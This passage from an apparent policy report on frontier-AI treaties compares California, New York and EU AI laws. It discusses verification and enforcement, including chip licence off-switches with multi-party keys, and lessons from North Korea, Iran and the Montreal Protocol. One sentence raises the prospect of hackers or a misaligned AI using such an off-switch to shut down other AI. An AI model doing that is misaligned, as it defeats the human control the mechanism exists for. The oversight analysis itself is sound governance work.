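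Assigning auditors to developers requires enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but few organisations can assess a frontier model. The same people also move among developers, regulators and research groups. Of those who worked on one recent report about California's AI law, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the state agency that receives incident reports.

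Back-checks would be harder to copy for AI. Smoke contains a definite amount of particles, and both sets of engineers in Gujarat measured it in the same way, but two competent AI evaluators might get different answers because one was better at drawing out what the model could do. Such disagreements would still be informative, particularly if one evaluator repeatedly missed dangers that others found. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have called for something similar, asking developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff.

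Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal rule. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements can prevent tests that are just for show. Evidence from Gujarat partly supports her, because audits there were compulsory before and after the reform but became much more honest once the incentives changed. However, that reform relied on a numerical limit for each pollutant, and AI safety mostly lacks such limits.

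### The laws that already bind developers

California, New York and the European Union all have laws on frontier AI. These laws are the closest existing equivalent to the domestic law a treaty would need.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must publish | a safety framework, and a report on each new model | information about their safety protocols | a summary of the training data |
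| Who checks | Attorney General, with incident reports going to the Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General, and an office in the Department of Financial Services | the European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | "without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
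| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

SB 53 mostly holds developers to plans they write themselves. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of an earlier draft that the bill set no particular standard for those plans. Large developers must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally, but these summaries are confidential.

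Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. The full requirements apply to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, so a single penalty can be at most 0.2 percent of their annual revenue.

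*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes the law's logic. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report presents this as a way to learn about a fast-changing technology before fixing detailed rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a similar case for starting with mandatory transparency.

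So far, California's SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on checking them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law includes no systematic way to check compliance and leaves the state to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is an advocacy group's view, but the Carnegie report agrees that California needs stronger evaluation and better information about serious incidents. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, because it holds them to commitments they write themselves.

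In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that create a register of AI auditors and set rules on their independence. Neither law requires developers to be audited, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. In November, his advisers recommended that the state set the safety standards itself, require independent testing from training onwards and have the power to order a dangerous model shut down, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

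New York's law follows the Californian model, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher penalties for repeat violations. It takes effect in January, so it has no record to judge yet. California's law has little record either. The state's first annual summary of incidents is due from January 2027, and ZwillGen notes that it will be anonymised, so it will not show the public which developer had which incident.

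The EU goes furthest. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires the developer to test it, reduce the risks and protect it from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signatories send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model, and generally use independent evaluators unless they cannot find qualified ones. A company that refuses to sign must still meet the act's requirements by other means.

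Unlike the two American states, the AI Office can test a model itself and demand the access it needs. It can also impose penalties that a large company would notice. A fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be €600 million for a developer with revenue of €20 billion. But the office gained the power to fine these developers only four months ago, so it is too early to tell how willing it is to use that power.

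The EU is in a similar position to a port state inspecting foreign tankers. An American or Chinese developer that wants European customers has to meet European rules, even if its own government is lenient. But the EU's AI Act does not cover military systems, and it gives the EU much less power over a model that a developer keeps for its own research. A company could avoid most of the EU's scrutiny by not offering its most capable model in Europe.

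## What can be done to a state that is caught violating?

The EU can fine American or Chinese developers that sell their models in Europe, but nobody can fine their governments. If either government broke a frontier-AI treaty, the other parties would have to agree that it had, then find a response that it couldn't block. Technical researchers often set this problem aside. Scher and Thiergart left enforcement out of their study of verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes between a treaty's rules, the institution that penalises violations and the technical mechanisms, but analyses only the mechanisms.

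### From suspicion to a finding

Most cases would probably start with evidence that proves little, such as a few hundred chips missing from a register. Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous evidence, roughly in order of severity:

1. Inspectors ask for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts like those in arms control.
2. They investigate the suspicious site more closely, for example by sampling more records and interviewing more staff.
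3. They ask for information that the treaty normally protects, which could eventually include the operator's code.
4. In an extreme case, they demand that the state switch off some or all of its declared chip clusters during the investigation.
5. The other parties apply part of a penalty, or apply it with some probability.

Baker and colleagues assume that an H100 costs $2 an hour, so switching off 100,000 of them would cost about $4.8 million a day. The parties could afford to compensate an innocent company for a week-long pause, but not for a pause after every false alarm. A pause also would not affect a hidden site.

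Partial penalties are meant to deter a state from committing a series of violations that are each too ambiguous to punish. If ten incidents each leave evidence that makes a violation 30 percent likely, a rule of punishing only near-certain violations would result in no penalty, while imposing 30 percent of the penalty each time would add up to three full penalties. But an unlucky innocent state would be penalized too, so it might be best to use only penalties that are easy to reverse, such as delaying a delivery of chips.

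A state may refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation and treat it as a sign of something worse, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Inspectors would then only have to show they were kept out. The state could still argue it had a good reason, as Iran now does.

### Who can block each response

| Response | Who must agree | Who can block or weaken it |
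|---|---|---|
| Consultation | accuser and suspect | the suspect, by stalling |
| Publicity | the accuser | nobody, though its own spies may not want to release the evidence |
| Loss of treaty benefits | usually the treaty's governing body | the suspect's friends, or the suspect itself if decisions need consensus |
| Reciprocal suspension | the injured party | nobody |
| Trade measures | each state that imposes them | states that keep trading |
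| Cutting off chip supply | the governments of the main suppliers | smugglers, other suppliers and the suspect's own chipmakers |
| Security Council measures | nine of the 15 members | the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France, by veto |
| Force | legally the Security Council, except in self-defence; in practice the attacker | a suspect that can retaliate |

The measures in the lower half of the table are of little use against the United States or China. Both can veto Security Council measures, and both have nuclear weapons, so the military action the draft treaty allows as a last resort is hardly credible against either. Security Council measures would be more useful against a smaller state that hosted a forbidden project.

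Cutting off chips is also a weaker threat because the United States already withholds its best chips from China through export controls, leaving less to withdraw. A treaty could restore some of this leverage by allowing monitored sales, which the United States could stop after a violation. China would need a different threat, such as restricting exports of rare earths. Cloud companies could also suspend a violator's accounts, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that customers can move to providers in less regulated countries, and that suspensions do not affect anyone who owns their own chips.

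Reciprocal suspension is the most credible response between the United States and China. International law allows a party to suspend all or part of a bilateral treaty if the other party seriously breaches it. If China trained one model above the cap, the United States could train one of the same size and then return to compliance. However, unlike a retaliatory tariff, which mostly costs money, this response would produce a second dangerous model and so increase the danger the treaty is meant to reduce.

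### Keys that could halt each other's chips

Some researchers would build the response to a violation into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure and an extra processor that could enforce agreed rules on each chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip itself. Each block would disable an essential piece of circuitry unless the chip had a valid licence.

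Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explore how treaties could use such devices. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a version in which states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. For example, a chip's licence might expire every day and need a signature from each state to renew. If one state refused to sign, the chips would stop without a vote or a military strike.

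Who can shut down a violator's chips depends on how many signatures the chips need to keep running. If a chip needs signatures from k of n keyholders, it stops when n − k + 1 of them refuse. When two rival states are the only keyholders, requiring both signatures lets either state stop the other's chips, while requiring one lets a violator keep its chips running by signing for itself. The parties can get a middle option only by adding a neutral third keyholder. If chips then need two of the three signatures, an accuser can stop a suspect's chips by persuading the neutral party to refuse as well, without the suspect's agreement. This fits the advice of Baker and colleagues, who want several parties to approve any enforcement action when a verification device can also act as an off-switch.

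A state that could unilaterally shut down its rival's chips might threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute, for example over Taiwan. The rival's hospitals, banks and armed forces might depend on those chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that hackers, or a misaligned AI system, could use an off-switch to shut down other AI. Governments that feared such a shutdown would have a defensive reason to secretly keep some unlocked chips, which would violate the treaty.

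A large data centre could exceed the draft treaty's cap within hours, so a daily licence could expire too late to stop it. An hourly licence would reduce that risk, but a network failure could then stop every chip in the country.

Petrie acknowledges that new chips take years to design and even longer to replace old ones. Scher and Thiergart thought one version of the add-on processor could be designed and tested in less than two years and fitted to existing chips. It still would not cover any chips the inspectors had not found.

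### North Korea left before anyone stopped it

North Korea admitted nuclear inspectors in 1992, and they soon found that its declaration of plutonium did not match their samples. When the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared sites in early 1993, North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked it to reconsider leaving but imposed no sanctions. The United States considered bombing North Korea's main reactor site, but that risked a war that could have devastated Seoul.

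Negotiation worked better for a while. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before its three months' notice ran out, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years and collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, announced that it was leaving the treaty with one day's notice, counting the days it had already served in 1993.

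North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006. The Security Council did not impose sanctions until that year, about 13 years after the IAEA first reported North Korea's non-compliance. The sanctions remain, but a Russian veto in March 2024 ended the UN's monitoring of them, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Nga và Trung Quốc phủ quyết đề xuất kéo dài giám sát* (2026). Finke notes that many states do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that the United States considers it to be in violation of that treaty. North Korea has nevertheless kept its weapons.

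Inspectors found the discrepancy in North Korea's case early, but the other states failed to agree on a penalty that was both acceptable to them and large enough to change North Korea's plans. The parties to an AI treaty would have much less time to agree on one.

### Iran kept its deal and still lost it

In 2015 Iran accepted monitored limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to the main limits. Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions.

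Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports that even France, which later accused Iran, dated its breaches from 2019. China's delegate said the American withdrawal had left Iran no choice, but Iran chose to enrich uranium to 60 percent when the deal's limit was 3.67 percent. Still, while Iran was complying, it had lost much of what it was promised, and the other parties had no effective way to penalise the United States or replace what Iran had lost.

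The Iran nuclear deal included a penalty for Iran, known as snapback, that was designed to get around the veto. Permanent members of the Security Council can normally veto sanctions. Under snapback, one party to the deal could report a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. A permanent member could veto only the continued relief. France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback in August 2025, shortly before the provision was due to expire. On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief received only four of the nine votes it needed, so no veto was necessary. The UN Secretariat says the sanctions returned on 27 September.

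Russia and China deny that they did. Tehran Times' *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC* reports Iran's argument that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and that the underlying resolution expired in October 2025.

Russia and China could not veto the return of UN sanctions on Iran, but they have obstructed enforcement. By September 2026 the committee overseeing the sanctions had no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had proposed members for a panel of experts to report violations, but they were never approved. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed a one-year renewal of the panel's mandate, although 11 Security Council members supported it. VOA reported that the American government also says Russia supplied Iran with attack helicopters in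 January 2026, in breach of the restored arms embargo. Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran expert at an American think tank, had told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge snapback, as the return of the sanctions is known, by whether its supporters recreated the panel. By that test it has failed, though American sanctions still hurt Iran.

An AI treaty could copy snapback by allowing monitored chip sales only while the parties kept renewing permission for them. It would also need to appoint and fund the people who enforce penalties before any violation occurs, so that a violator's allies could not leave those posts empty.

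### What happened after force

Separately, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) says the agency had been investigating the sites since 2018, and that the board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council three times before doing so on 9 September 2026. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) reports that Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block any action.

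The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged facilities, so force may well have slowed the programme. But Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The agency no longer knows how much is left. It also does not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

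The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the war has not formally ended. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war formally ends. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that he suspects the request for access is partly meant to find out how well American weapons worked. His suspicion is a convenient excuse, but inspectors' findings could help someone plan another attack.

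Bombing a data centre could have a similar effect. It would destroy chips that take time to replace, but the owner might already have copied the model elsewhere. The owner would also probably expel the inspectors who could have looked for the copy.

### How to leave a treaty

Iran may also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself. Its parliament was debating this in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The treaty lets a country withdraw if it judges that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests.

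Finke surveyed the exit terms of comparable agreements on weapons and the environment. The terms mostly cover how one state can leave. None of the agreements lists conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose.

| Agreement | Notice required | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea, in 1993 and 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | nobody |
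| New START | 3 months | nobody, though Russia suspended its participation |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | the United States, which left in 2002 |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 1 year | the United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 1 year | nobody |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan, in 1934 |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X says three.)

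For an AI treaty, he recommends a four-month waiting period before a member can leave. He imagines that a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so if members had to wait longer than that to leave, the outsider could catch up while they were still bound. Four months is fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

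This reasoning depends on a high cap, which Finke assumes would take roughly a large American data centre to reach. About 4,100 H100s could reach the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a week, and an outsider might already have a building to put them in. His scenario also concerns newcomers, whereas the United States or China would already have data centres if it left, and could exceed the cap within hours of the notice expiring. The notice period would then mainly give the other side time to prepare or negotiate, provided inspections continued until the last day.

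A violator could also give notice of withdrawal just as inspectors were closing in, as North Korea did. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a state cannot complete its withdrawal while it is involved in an armed conflict. An AI treaty could similarly keep a state bound until inspectors had finished any open investigation. A determined state would ignore this, but it would be openly in breach and could not claim to have left legally.

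Drafters could omit the exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave a treaty without one unless the parties intended to allow it, the nature of the treaty implies it, or all parties consent. Finke would prefer to omit the clause if no outsider could realistically catch up, but he warns that states with too little freedom to leave are more likely to cheat. As a compromise, he proposes a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties can't agree on the conditions, they can extend the treaty by two years or end it.

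### Is reputation enough?

Finke expects that, without hardware that lets states halt each other's AI development, only minor material factors would bind the great powers, and they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. This probably understates one material factor, which is that states deal with each other repeatedly, so one that cheats loses the other side's restraint. For the United States or China, the prospect of a rival racing ahead again could matter far more than criticism.

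Reputation seems to have some effect on compliance, as with the IMF members that promised not to restrict payments. But that promise was much easier to keep than a cap on frontier AI would be. The United States has left the ABM Treaty, the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement (twice), and other governments still negotiate with it. An Iranian lawmaker quoted in Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* cites American withdrawals to argue that an Iranian withdrawal should not surprise anyone.

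A violation damages a state's reputation only among those who believe it was at fault. Western governments blame Iran for the collapse of the nuclear deal, while Russia and China blame the United States. Governments would probably divide similarly over an American or Chinese AI violation, especially if the evidence were secret. Clear rules and published findings from a neutral inspectorate would make it harder for them to disagree about who was at fault.

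Finke adds that reputation is worth more if countries with advanced AI still gain a lot from trading with countries without it, and he is unsure whether they will. A government that expected a secret training run to give it a decisive lead might think it would soon no longer need its trading partners' trust. Concern for reputation may therefore be enough to prevent late reports and small breaches, but it would be weakest at deterring a secret training run, which the other side would fear most.

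## When has industry supported a treaty that restricted it?

The United States and China would be so hard to penalise that a frontier-AI treaty would be easier to maintain if the companies it restricted also supported it. Companies have sometimes supported treaties that restricted them. The largest maker of ozone-destroying chemicals came to support a treaty against those chemicals, and American chemical companies helped write the rules for inspecting their own plants. Drug companies were much less willing to accept inspections for biological weapons.

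### DuPont's long opposition

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are non-toxic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In the mid-1970s the American company DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). In 1974 two chemists at the University of California proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation.

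DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but it also argued against regulation, warning that industries linked to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Large consumer-goods companies began giving up CFC propellants in 1975, and American regulators still went on to phase out most aerosol uses, despite DuPont's opposition. European governments rejected this approach, so their producers kept making CFCs for aerosols. American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the global market because of the aerosol ban and were left with spare capacity, and real prices stayed flat for more than a decade.

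When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organise a trade association to resist them. Scientists then lowered their forecasts of ozone loss, the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone, and that September the company announced its support for international limits. A year later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which aimed to halve CFC use by the end of the century.

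DuPont still resisted deeper cuts. In early March 1988 it told senators that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to *Du Pont*, a hostile account by the campaign group Greenpeace. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs (*Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, Los Angeles Times).

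### Profit, regulation, lawsuits or science?

DuPont said it based its decision on the science. One of its scientists sat on the panel, and an executive testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. The timing fits this account. But Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had already decided in 1986, while scientists were still debating the cause of the ozone hole, that its future lay in substitutes.

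DuPont stood to make higher profits from the substitutes. It expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs, and few competitors could master the complicated chemistry and afford the hundreds of millions of dollars of investment. Customers would probably pay, because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. However, DuPont had known about possible substitutes since the late 1970s and had shelved them because nobody would buy them while cheap CFCs were available. The prospect of profit alone therefore doesn't explain why the company acted in 1986.

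The threat of American regulation explains the timing better. EPA officials said that only an immediate cut of 85 percent would stop chlorine from building up, and the head of the industry's lobby thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless companies acted. DuPont had already lost business to Europe under a rule that applied mainly in the United States. It preferred a treaty that restricted everyone, and its support depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage.

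Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, do not report fear of lawsuits over skin cancer as a motive. It may have played some part, but a patient could hardly have traced a tumour to one producer's gas.

These explanations are mostly compatible. The science made regulation likely, regulation would make substitutes profitable, and DuPont was well placed to sell them. DuPont gained less than it had hoped, because Congress taxed the windfall from scarcer CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. Electronics companies also found ways to clean circuit boards without CFCs or their substitutes, or to avoid cleaning them.

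### A trade ban and a fund

The Montreal Protocol also gave governments reasons to join. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect in 1989, and they later had to stop exporting to them as well. A non-member could escape the ban by showing that it met the treaty's limits. Countries that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers, and they stood to lose more trade as more countries joined.

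Developing countries objected that they had not caused ozone depletion, since industrialised countries consumed more than 80 percent of CFCs. But developing countries' use was growing quickly, so the Montreal Protocol would have failed without them. In 1990 richer members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching from CFCs. Governments rejected compulsory licensing of the new technology, a decision that protected DuPont and the other large producers.

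The Montreal Protocol has ended 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

### Banned gas in Chinese foam

Even this treaty was seriously violated. The phase-out of CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam, should have been complete by 2010. In May 2018 scientists reported that the atmosphere contained much more of it than it should have, and that someone in East Asia was probably making it again. Emissions had been rising since about 2013.

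In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12. The team could not locate the rest of the increase, partly because monitoring stations cover only some regions.

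The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found many of the users. Its 2018 report *Blowing It* described evidence from eighteen companies in ten Chinese provinces. Several admitted knowing that CFC-11 was illegal. PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* reported that they used it because it made better foam and was typically about $150 a tonne cheaper. One factory kept a stock of the legal alternative "just for show" when inspectors came, and the illegal producers kept moving to avoid inspections.

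Chinese authorities had already closed some illegal plants, but the publicity led them to begin a broader campaign. The national plastics association asked companies to boycott illegal blowing agents, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China Takes Action on Illegal CFC-11 Production and Use Following EIA Report*. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, slightly below their level before the violation. The decline probably came soon enough to avoid a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. But up to 112,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 may remain in foam and other products in the region, and much of it could eventually leak.

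At $150 a tonne, using those 112,000 tonnes would have saved the buyers only about $17 million. The treaty's incentives did not affect them, because the trade ban did not apply to China, which was a member, and DuPont's profits from substitutes did not help a small foam maker whose competitors were cheating. The violation lasted about five years before scientists reported it, even though CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and instruments can detect it far from its source.

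### Chemical companies that helped to design inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention cost the chemical industry much less than the Montreal Protocol could have cost DuPont. American chemical companies were not making chemical weapons, so the treaty did not take away a product. Their main concerns were paperwork and protecting trade secrets.

The chemical industry at first had serious concerns about a treaty banning chemical weapons. In 1989 Will Carpenter of Monsanto said that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". Senators quoted this to Frederick Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), at a hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). Webber replied that this was no longer the industry's position, because companies had spent years helping to draft the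 inspection rules and testing them in practice.

Under those rules, a plant that faced routine inspections could agree in advance on what inspectors would see. An inspector who leaked secrets could face personal penalties. The rules also exempted small quantities and whole industries, so 90 percent of the roughly 2,000 American companies with duties under the treaty only had to complete a short form. About 200 facilities had to file reports and accept inspections.

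American exporters also stood to lose business if the Senate refused to ratify, because American negotiators had insisted on trade restrictions against non-members. The CMA estimated that the restrictions could put $600 million a year at risk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC*, though the association had an incentive to choose a high figure. It had worked on the treaty for nearly 20 years, so the restrictions probably explain the urgency of its lobbying in 1997 better than they explain its support in general.

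The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, also found that American companies might eventually sell more to other members if countries harmonised their export controls. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, opponents at the Heritage Foundation suggested that the industry wanted to sell dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber called such accusations shameful.

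Smaller companies were divided. The Office of Technology Assessment found that reporting would be a proportionately heavier burden for them, and an executive from Dixie Chemical feared that visitors could copy its process by seeing how it arranged and ran its equipment. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, argued that such rules help keep competitors out because large companies cope with them so much better. But a trade association whose 260 members were typically small businesses also supported ratification. The Senate approved the treaty later that month.

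### The drug industry and the biological protocol

The drug companies' trade association, PhRMA, also supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC* records. General hostility to arms control therefore does not explain why PhRMA resisted part of a proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that had no inspectors.

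Drug companies had more to lose from a biological inspection. A single strain of bacteria can represent a large share of a company's investment, and a thief can grow more from a tiny sample. Companies also worried that a visit would make the public suspect them of developing weapons. They had become warier after the State Department mishandled a Russian delegation's visit to a Pfizer plant in Indiana in 1994.

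PhRMA accepted some verification. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, a joint paper by Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues (2000), reported that industry accepted yearly declarations of relevant facilities and investigations of suspected violations, but opposed visits that were not prompted by an accusation. The Federation of American Scientists considered such visits essential. Both groups wanted site managers, not the government, to decide what inspectors could see.

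The United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention on 25 July 2001, after more than six years of negotiations. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not improve verification and would endanger national security and business secrets. He denied that drug-industry lobbying had decided the matter, according to the State Department's *Transcript* (International Information Programs, 2001). But BioCentury's *Bush revisits biowarfare treaty* (2001) attributed the rejection to the industry's fear of espionage.

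Rosenberg's *Allergic Reaction* gives a more persuasive account, although she was a prominent supporter of the protocol. She says American officials encouraged companies to criticise it and used those objections to hide the officials' own concerns. The draft already exempted most pharmaceutical facilities from declarations, banned sampling during ordinary visits and let the host country control access. The United States criticised the draft as weak after demanding several of the provisions that weakened it. European drug companies, often part of the same multinationals as the American ones, had worked with governments that supported the protocol.

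Industry probably helped to weaken the draft, which made it easier to dismiss as ineffective. But the US government would probably have rejected it anyway. The Pentagon and the CIA had secret biodefence research to protect, and the United States had maintained since 1991 that nobody could verify compliance with the convention. Tucker reports in *Seeking Biosecurity Without Verification* that in December 2009 the Obama administration also declined to revive the negotiations.

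### Which conditions would frontier AI meet?

Four conditions help to explain where industry gave its support. Three treaties are too few to show that any of them is essential.

| Condition | Montreal Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft biological protocol | Frontier-AI treaty with a training cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A profitable substitute | yes, for large producers | unnecessary, as companies made no weapons | unnecessary, for the same reason | none obvious |
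| Outsiders lose market access | yes | yes, for some chemicals | no comparable penalty | a threat to smaller countries, but less to the US or China |
| Rivals carry the same burden | yes, except where companies cheated | broadly, though it weighed more on small firms | yes, among members | only if both powers join and cheating is hard |
| Inspectors protect secrets | a minor issue | yes, after years of trials | drug companies were not convinced | designs exist, but not a complete tested system |

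The largest difference from the CFC case is that frontier AI has no substitute. The new refrigerants did the same job as CFCs, whereas a training cap is meant to prevent more capable models. DuPont was also leaving a mature business with thin margins, while frontier developers that accept a cap would be restricting their main source of growth. Maxwell and Briscoe thought the ozone treaty benefited from spreading its costs thinly among many users, and doubted that climate policy would have this advantage. A cap on AI would probably lack it too, because much of the cost would fall on a few developers and chipmakers.

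However, a cap could make existing models more valuable. Under the draft treaty, owners of models above the cap could keep building products around them, stop paying for ever larger training runs and worry less about a newcomer overtaking them. These benefits might well attract the leading developer, and they resemble the windfall DuPont stood to make from scarcer CFCs.

The draft's cap would be much less attractive to a developer that was behind. Dozens of models already exceed the cap, and some are free to download, so competition could still keep prices low. Investors who had paid for rapid growth would also lose money. A cap set well above today's models would protect leading developers less, because rivals could catch up. A safety standard might give a developer a better substitute product than a cap would, if that developer could meet the standard first and sell a model while its rivals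 waited.

Developers already say that they want equal burdens. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, reports that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures fell short, and that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A treaty would answer that objection if it bound Chinese and American developers alike. But under the same cap, a developer with a lead would give up more than the others. And if one company cheated undetected, its compliant competitors would be at a disadvantage, as were the Chinese foam makers that obeyed the law.

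The threat of losing market access would work best on a developer that is based in a smaller country and needs foreign chips and customers. The United States and China each have a large home market, and export controls have already reduced their trade in advanced chips.

An AI model's secrets are more like those of a bacterial strain than those of a chemical process, because anyone who copies the model's parameters has the whole product. The chemical industry's change of position suggests that developers should help design and test inspection methods before governments agree on the treaty's text. The drug industry's proposals show the risk of involving developers, since a site manager who can keep inspectors away from trade secrets can use the same power to hide a violation.

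Governments could also make a treaty more attractive to companies by giving them reason to expect stricter rules at home. DuPont supported international limits partly because it expected stricter domestic ones. American AI developers have less reason to expect this, because the president says he will not slow AI development. A credible plan for domestic regulation might therefore do more to win their support than further concessions in a treaty.

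## Have AI developers kept promises that nothing forced them to keep?

American developers face few strict safety rules at home, but they have made many voluntary promises. They made promises to the White House in 2023, to governments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. They faced no set penalty for breaking these promises, so how well they kept them gives some idea of how they might treat a treaty that nobody enforced.

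### The White House commitments of 2023

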